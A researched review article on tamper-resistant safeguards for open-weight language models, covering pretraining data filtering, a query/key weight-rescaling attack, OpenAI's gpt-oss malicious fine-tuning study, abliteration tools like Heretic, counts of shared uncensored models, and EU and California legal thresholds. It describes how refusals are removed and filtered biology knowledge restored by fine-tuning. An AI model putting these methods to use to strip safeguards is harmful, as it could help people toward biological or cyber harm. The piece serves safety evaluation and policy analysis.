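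Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one full-weight run costs about $50. They interpret the reported 17 hours on two processors as the total for all four runs, or roughly nine processor-hours each. The number of operations required supports this interpretation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ in total, which one H200 running at 40% of its top speed would complete in about nine hours.

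They also write that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That is less certain, because O'Brien's models withstood an attack that costs $50, and nobody has measured how much more training a successful attack would need.

### What the filter doesn't cover

A model can use hazardous information that it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on a paper's abstract, with the help of another language model. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

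Circuit breaking helped here because it stops a model from reasoning well about the supplied text. But no defense in the paper withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text. Deep Ignorance discloses the weakness to supplied information in its abstract, so this result doesn't contradict its main claim.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suspect that a model learns precise scientific knowledge from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, but can pick up a willingness to help with anything from almost any text.

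### Multiplying the queries and dividing the keys

SpecDef had shown that a defender can change how a model trains by rescaling its weights in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. Rosati and colleagues then used a simpler rescaling as an attack.

As a language model reads, it works out how much each token should draw on every other token. It does this by computing a list of numbers called a query for one token and a list called a key for the other, then multiplying the two lists together. If an attacker multiplies all the query weights by α and divides all the key weights by α, the product stays the same:

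$$(\alpha q) \cdot (k / \alpha) = q \cdot k$$

This is a change of coordinates, like giving the length of a room in feet instead of meters. Under plain gradient descent, the rescaling has the same effect as dividing the learning rate for the query weights by α² and multiplying the rate for the key weights by α². With α = 8, each rate changes by a factor of 64. The attacker needs no data for this, only one pass through the query and key weights.

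Rosati and colleagues downloaded the unfiltered and strongly filtered models and trained them on 1,173 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, holding back another 100. Each attack updated all the weights 293 times, using four questions per update. They ran each attack with three random seeds.

| Model | α | Score on training questions | Score on held-out questions | Median updates to first reach 60% in training |
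|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions. In the reverse experiment, rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the hazardous text. Slower learning is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model lacks knowledge.

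In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and call the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Later they limit their conclusion to these particular runs and this training budget. The experiment supports only this narrower claim.

The two models matched at 69% on questions the attacker already had the answers to. The held-out questions better measure what an attacker would gain from the model, and on those, rescaling closed about 9 points of the 15-point gap between the two models. The remaining 6 points are six questions out of 100, so they could be noise. But the improvement is also only about nine questions, and all three seeds used the same 100.

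The experiment also doesn't rescale the unfiltered model by 8, so the comparison between 69.3% and 68.9% is between a tuned attack and an untuned one. An attacker could try the same rescaling to speed up training on the unfiltered model, and if that model also gained 9 points, the filter's advantage would be intact.

The reverse experiment may have damaged the unfiltered model instead of just slowing its learning. With α = 1/24, the effective learning rate for the query weights is 576 times higher. The model ended at 42.7% on the held-out questions, but O'Brien and colleagues had measured it at 52.8% on the whole test before any attack. A model that only learned slowly shouldn't end up below its starting score, though the comparison isn't conclusive because the questions and scoring differ somewhat.

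### Training on papers or on the test

The two papers didn't use comparable attack data. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers and then tested whether the model could answer questions about them, while Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the test itself.

This matters because models can raise their WMDP-Bio scores by exploiting patterns in the answer options. O'Brien's team found that three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options. The rescaled filtered model's 54.0% is in that range, and the unscaled one's 45.3% is close to the score from always choosing the longest answer. Training on over a thousand of the questions is a good way to learn such patterns. General practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't seem to be enough, since it raised the scores of O'Brien's models by only about two points on the robust subset.

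The choice of data also explains why the filter looked weak in this experiment even before rescaling. The filtered model first reached 60% on the training questions after 150 updates, 1.2 times as many as the 125 the unfiltered model needed. The team checked the scores only every 25 updates, so this difference is a single checking interval.

The attack stayed within the stated limits on steps and text, using under 3% of the 10,000 steps and far less text than allowed. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't test rescaled weights, but it doesn't exclude them either, and its claim is about fine-tuning attacks in general, so it seems fair to count the attack as within the limits. It is less clear that the attack broke the safeguard. After the same training, the rescaled filtered model still scored below the unfiltered model, though slightly above the unfiltered model's published score before any attack.

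A better test would rescale both models by several factors, train them on O'Brien's papers and score them on the robust subset. Five factors and three seeds for each model would take 30 runs, or about 270 processor-hours, and cost around $1,350 at the $5 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The test should also include the optimizers people normally use for language models, because the α² rule holds only for plain gradient descent.

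### Absent knowledge can be quick to learn

The main result of the October paper is mathematical and doesn't depend on this experiment. Rosati and colleagues proved that removing all the harmful information from a model doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need many steps to restore the capability. They measured information by how much the model reveals about the removed data or the correct answers, and showed that the attacker may need only one step even when the model reveals nothing about either.

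Their example is a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model outputs ax. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input and gives away nothing about the answer. The loss is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

At a = 0 the slope is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, where the model is always right. Any guarantee based only on the absence of information must also hold for this model, so it can't ensure that an attack will take more than one step.

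If the model instead outputs abx, the developer can release it with a = 0 and b = 1, or with both weights at 0. Both versions output 0 for every input and contain equally little information. An attacker can restore the first version in a single step. Gradient descent can't restore the second, because changing either weight alone has no effect on the output. How easily an attacker can restore a model depends on how its outputs respond to changes in the weights, which can't be determined from the outputs at release.

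Harmful behavior can also take longer to recover even when the model keeps all the information. Suppose a one-weight model trains on one harmful example and ten safe ones, and each safe example halves the weight. For an attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 and a target loss of 0.1, the paper's formula gives a hitting time of two steps if the harmful example comes last and eight if it comes first. The sign of the weight reveals the harmful label in both cases.

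The one-step example is extreme because the input already contains the answer. A question about a virus usually doesn't contain its answer, so a filtered language model has more to learn, but it starts with general skills that help. In one of the paper's experiments, a small pretrained model that had not been trained to distinguish world news from business news learned to do so in about 75 updates. A model of the same design with random weights still hadn't learned to after 1,000.

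Rosati and colleagues say their result limits what removal can guarantee, not how useful filtering is. A developer who wants to claim that a filter slows attackers has to measure the delay, including on versions of the model rescaled to learn quickly.

### Other filtered models

Those measurements vary enormously. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the largest one on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took about 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien's models had resisted fine-tuning on 300 million.

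Part of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning many facts. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate.

Their own defense keeps the filter and, every 50 training steps, adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In a model with a billion parameters, this raised the number of tokens an attack needs about 20-fold, to 2.09 million, with little loss of general ability. The increase was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may keep growing with model size. But even an attack with 2 million tokens is very small.

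*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and this filtering took longer to undo. Undoing the strict filter took 350 steps of 260,000 tokens each, or 91 million tokens, while undoing a weaker filter took 325 steps.

Filters on biological models have been cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences but left out those of viruses. In their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, as it did for Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes an attack on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Training it for 50 steps on related viruses, without the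 excluded data, induced the capability the filter was meant to prevent. This took less than an hour on one processor.

Casper and O'Brien, who led *Deep Ignorance*, have also become more cautious. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), they and their colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process sufficiently onerous.

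In an online post from fall 2026, O'Brien (2026) worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering" and that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien is concerned that attackers can fine-tune a filtered model on relevant data or put the information in the prompt, and doesn't mention the rescaling experiments. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had played down the risk from prompts, arguing that someone who can search for a document gains little from having a model read it. O'Brien now considers that a mistake, because AI agents have become much more useful even to people who already have the relevant skills.

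## gpt-oss and the attacker that an open release has to reckon with

The defenses described so far are meant to make tampering slow or difficult. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, its researchers instead assumed that attackers would get past the safeguards and asked how dangerous the models would then be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the larger model's refusals themselves, trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and compared the result with other models.

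They point out that developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe prompts. This tests the model as released, but a determined attacker will change the model before using it.

In the tests of TAR, a high score on hazardous biology after an attack meant that the defense had failed, while in OpenAI's study it could have meant that the model was too dangerous to release, regardless of the resources the attack used. OpenAI therefore didn't have to justify a limit on training steps. It still had to make assumptions about the attacker's skill and money, because these affect how capable the attacked model can become.

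### An attacker with a million dollars

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, and who can collect specialized data. Even $1 million is about 20,000 times the roughly $50 that Maiwald and colleagues estimate for one run of the biology attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. This hypothetical attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. TAR's creators set a similar upper limit, reasoning that someone who can train such a model doesn't need to tamper with one.

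The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behavior more likely when a grader scores it highly. They ran it on the system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. To remove the refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. With mild tuning of the settings, refusals fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI let the model browse the web during training and gave it a mix of public and internal datasets, including the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, which most of the other studies use as a test. In early trials, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols for gpt-oss to find. They note that a novice would lack the expertise to put together some of this data.

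For hacking, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model could type commands into a computer and browse the web, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions.

### Slightly less capable than o3

OpenAI compared the attacked model mainly with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, its safety policy defines High as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and added three open models from other companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

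| Biology test | Attacked gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | one point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on the stages of creating a threat | lower | no clear difference |
| Finding errors in protocols that aren't online | lower | clearly higher |

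The attacked model did better than experts on the written answers but worse at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that task. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Training barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every model scored zero in the simulated computer networks unless it received hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. The model also mostly ignored the browser, and many of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The researchers estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They think this many attempts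 might be feasible when searching public code for flaws but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

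The comparison with other open models was uneven because the team didn't fine-tune them or give them the same tools. The team acknowledges that this understates how dangerous those models could become. This errs on the side of caution, since it makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it may have been.

A worse problem with comparing each release only with existing models is that small increases add up. Suppose ten companies in turn release a model that scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Each can truthfully say its own release added little, but together they have raised the score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this concern themselves and say developers should consider absolute risk as well.

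"Worst-case" in the title is also stronger than the experiments can support. The team lists several reasons it may not have reached the model's maximum ability, including small datasets, simple tools and no further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. As with hitting times, an untried attack may do better. The weights stay the same while training methods and tools improve, so an attacker two years after the release may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025.

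### What METR reviewed

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR considered six of the 17 most urgent, and it counts five of those as implemented and one as partly addressed.

OpenAI partly addressed the request for clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't say what they were or how it had chosen them. The missing details matter because METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, with scores above experts' on three of four biology tests. A model slightly less capable than o3 could therefore be close too, and some of the test results are uncertain by several percentage points. Outsiders can't tell from the published results how far below the threshold such a model was.

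METR's review covered only improvements OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

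METR also notes a gap in the threat model. A biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the new weights. Anyone could then build on that model instead of OpenAI's. METR wasn't asked to consider this case, which it describes as out of scope.

Even so, OpenAI's testing was unusual. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025, as of that October. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens after tampering, and they knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published results from malicious fine-tuning before release. None of the ten developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering, though they may have done it without reporting it. There was therefore no documented use of methods like RepNoise and TAR in these models.

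### From 20 cents to seven figures

The money and time needed for tampering depend a lot on the attacker's goal. Removing refusals takes very little of either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. Heretic, a free program for abliteration, needs only two typed instructions and can finish within minutes, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The head of an AI security company told the reporters that Heretic runs on a laptop costing about $400.

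These are costs for ordinary models. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning on a model with tamper-resistant safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The dollar figure fits the earlier estimate of about $50 for 10,000 steps on a *Deep Ignorance* model. The time seems a little short for a model of that size, since those 10,000 steps took about nine hours on one processor. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take 54 minutes, or about seven minutes if the work were split perfectly among eight processors.

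Computing may not be the main expense for someone who wants to add dangerous knowledge to a model. O'Brien and colleagues thought good attack data might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is a serious obstacle. The attacker OpenAI imagines wants the most capable model possible and has a budget in the millions.

Reaching a 500-step limit therefore costs very little, at least for models of this size. A defense that raised the cost of removal a hundredfold, from $5 to $500, would stop some casual users but hardly anyone with a serious plan.

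### The case for assuming no limit

Some researchers argue that a defense for open weights should have to withstand an attacker with no fixed budget, and they have several reasons that support one another.

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can enforce a limit on how an attacker fine-tunes it. If a paper tests a defense against 500 steps of fine-tuning, an attacker can still run more.

A failed attempt also costs the attacker only the price of the computing time. Suppose each attempt costs $50 and has an independent 5% chance of success. Then 45 attempts cost $2,250, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. If 45 people each try once, the chance is the same and each person spends only $50.

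The developer, meanwhile, can't fix the model after release. Casper and colleagues compare gpt-oss with GPT-4o, a closed model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss, and people were downloading the larger version more than three million times a month. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A defense therefore has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of at the time of release. Rosati and colleagues published their rescaling attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models 14 months after the paper that introduced the models.

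The last reason is that one successful attacker can share the result. Suppose a defense raises the cost of removing a safeguard from $50 to $100,000. If one person pays this and uploads the modified model, everyone else can download it. So even a defense that would stop nearly everyone fails if it doesn't stop the most capable person willing to share.

### Thousands of shared copies

People do share modified models, in large numbers. These counts come from Hugging Face:

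| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | models with safeguards removed, among over 700,000 language models | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | original modified models, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | all related listings, including compressed copies, merged models and datasets | 12,360 |
| Michigan Public | abliterated models, May 2026 | over 6,000 |

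The numbers shouldn't be added together, because the same model can appear in several counts. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also searched in different ways. 10a Labs had a language model classify the listings and didn't check a sample by hand, so its figures could be too high or too low. The growth is harder to dispute, since Michigan Public reports that Hugging Face listed only about 600 abliterated models in 2024.

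gpt-oss is among the models people have modified. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, reports that hundreds of abliterated versions have appeared since its release. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's study, which had assumed that people would remove the refusals.

Copies also make removing a model from a website less effective. According to 10a Labs, other users have repackaged each original model an average of 2.4 times, usually compressing it to run on ordinary computers. Hugging Face no longer hosts the account of one redistributor that had published 936 such versions, but 10a Labs writes that downstream copies survive elsewhere. But one producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the 8,164 repackaged versions, or more than nine each, while the other models average fewer than two. Some obscure models may have no copies.

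The harm is much harder to count. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found an average of 15,461 downloads per modified model, but a few popular models can raise such an average, and one had over 2.5 million. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend modified models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, such as testing computer security or simulating a terrorist attack for police training.

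These counts are strong evidence that people will share models whose refusals they have removed, but much weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge. 10a Labs counted models whose creators had targeted refusals, and removing refusals doesn't restore missing knowledge. Nobody has made a comparable count of models in which someone restored dangerous knowledge that the developer had removed. There may be hardly any, since so few developers report removing it.

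### Why difficulty might still matter

An attacker with unlimited resources could train a new model, so safeguards in someone else's model would make no difference. Defenders who reject the unlimited attacker as a standard usually start with this point. They can also argue that most real attackers have far less money and skill than the standard assumes.

Heretic, a tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command, gives some support to this. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original modified models a month in the 22 months before its release in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of people or groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Removing refusals had long been possible, but apparently many people didn't bother until Heretic made it easy. If that small difficulty had deterred them, a defense that added more might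 deter some of them again.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since interest in modified models was growing anyway. Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, so other methods would have produced roughly 155 a month, still well above the earlier 89. Some of those 155 may be Heretic models that their creators didn't label.

The same history also supports the other side. The skilled minority was already publishing about 89 models a month, so people who couldn't remove refusals themselves could download a model from someone who had. The number of new applications on GitHub started to rise quickly in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links this rise to Ollama, a program that lets users download and run a model with one command. The deciding factor for these users seems to have been how easily they could get a modified model, and a tamper-resistant safeguard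 doesn't make that harder once somebody has uploaded one.

People are less likely to share a modified model when the modification is expensive or its purpose is criminal. Hobbyists who remove refusals often want an audience, but someone who has spent $500,000 to give a model knowledge of biological weapons has good reasons to keep it secret. A defense that makes an attack this expensive might therefore protect against everyone who can't pay, even if it fails against the few who can. But a defender can't rely on expensive modifications staying private. The start-up in METR's example would have no reason for secrecy, since it would be publishing what it considers a useful scientific model.

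An attacker's other options also limit how much protection a defense can offer. If training an equally capable model costs $50 million, there is no point in making tampering cost $100 million. The limit is much lower if another company has already released a similar model without the safeguard, because the attacker can use that one. OpenAI gave extra weight to comparisons with existing models for a related reason. A tamper-resistant safeguard is therefore worth most in a model more capable than any unprotected alternative, and its value falls as other open models catch up.

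For the same reason, delay has some value. Open models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If a safeguard held for a year after release, others could use that time to prepare, for example by patching software or improving screening for dangerous DNA orders. But the delays so far have been measured in training steps, which take minutes or hours for the defenses in this dispute. A defense could produce a delay of months only if it forced attackers to discover a new method or collect hard-to-get data, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

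A safeguard can also be worthwhile if it only prevents accidental damage. Özcan and colleagues point out that standard tests often miss such damage. Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef for non-adversarial settings, where a developer can reasonably test for 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning because ordinary users don't search for the most damaging fine-tuning settings.

The argument for an unlimited attacker is correct that, in cases of deliberate misuse, defenders can't choose the attacker's budget to suit themselves, but real attackers don't have infinite money. Developers of an open release have to plan for the most capable people who have a reason to modify the model, including those who will publish the result for everyone else. These people won't spend more than it would cost to get the same capability another way. For a leading open model, that could be millions of dollars, which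 makes OpenAI's imagined attacker far more realistic than one who stops after 500 steps.

OpenAI's approach is enough only while the attacked model isn't very dangerous, because then it hardly matters how easily someone can attack it. Once open models are dangerous without their safeguards, a developer who wants to release one has to know how much work it takes to remove those safeguards. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues. They write that safe releases will then probably require new methods, and they cite TAR and Booster as examples of work in this direction.

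### Legal thresholds for modified models

Lawmakers have had to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. They state their thresholds in computing power, so the thresholds somewhat resemble the budgets in defense papers, but they are far higher.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. Below those thresholds, a modified copy would generally have counted as a "derivative" of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable harm, and to test for the risks of later modifications.

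The bill's definition of a fine-tuned derivative is awkwardly drafted. It mentions a cost above $10 million, so a very literal reader could conclude that cheaper fine-tuning didn't produce a derivative at all. That reading would have excluded almost every attack in this dispute, but it probably wasn't intended, because the bill's definition of post-training modifications expressly includes removing safeguards.

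On the more natural reading, an attacker with OpenAI's seven-figure budget would have stayed below the $10 million threshold. If the bill had become law and applied to the model, the original developer would have remained responsible for preventing harm from the modified copy.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough criterion, which is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't determine or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) and a third of 10²³ for others.

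Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to meet the European Commission's one-third criterion. The biology attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 16,000 times fewer. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

Modifications that remove safeguards need so little computing that they fall below the threshold, which Gomes calls a regulatory blind spot. But the threshold is meant to determine who has to carry out duties such as documenting the new training data and having a copyright policy. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission explains that it set the threshold high so that most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. Someone planning a biological attack would ignore a much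 lower threshold, while a company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service transcripts would have to do the paperwork.

The Commission's reasoning also suggests that it expects the original provider to account for foreseeable modifications. It makes large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such extensive changes will affect systemic risk. That reason is hard to apply to a $50 fine-tuning run or a few minutes with Heretic, which any developer of an open model can foresee and test before release.
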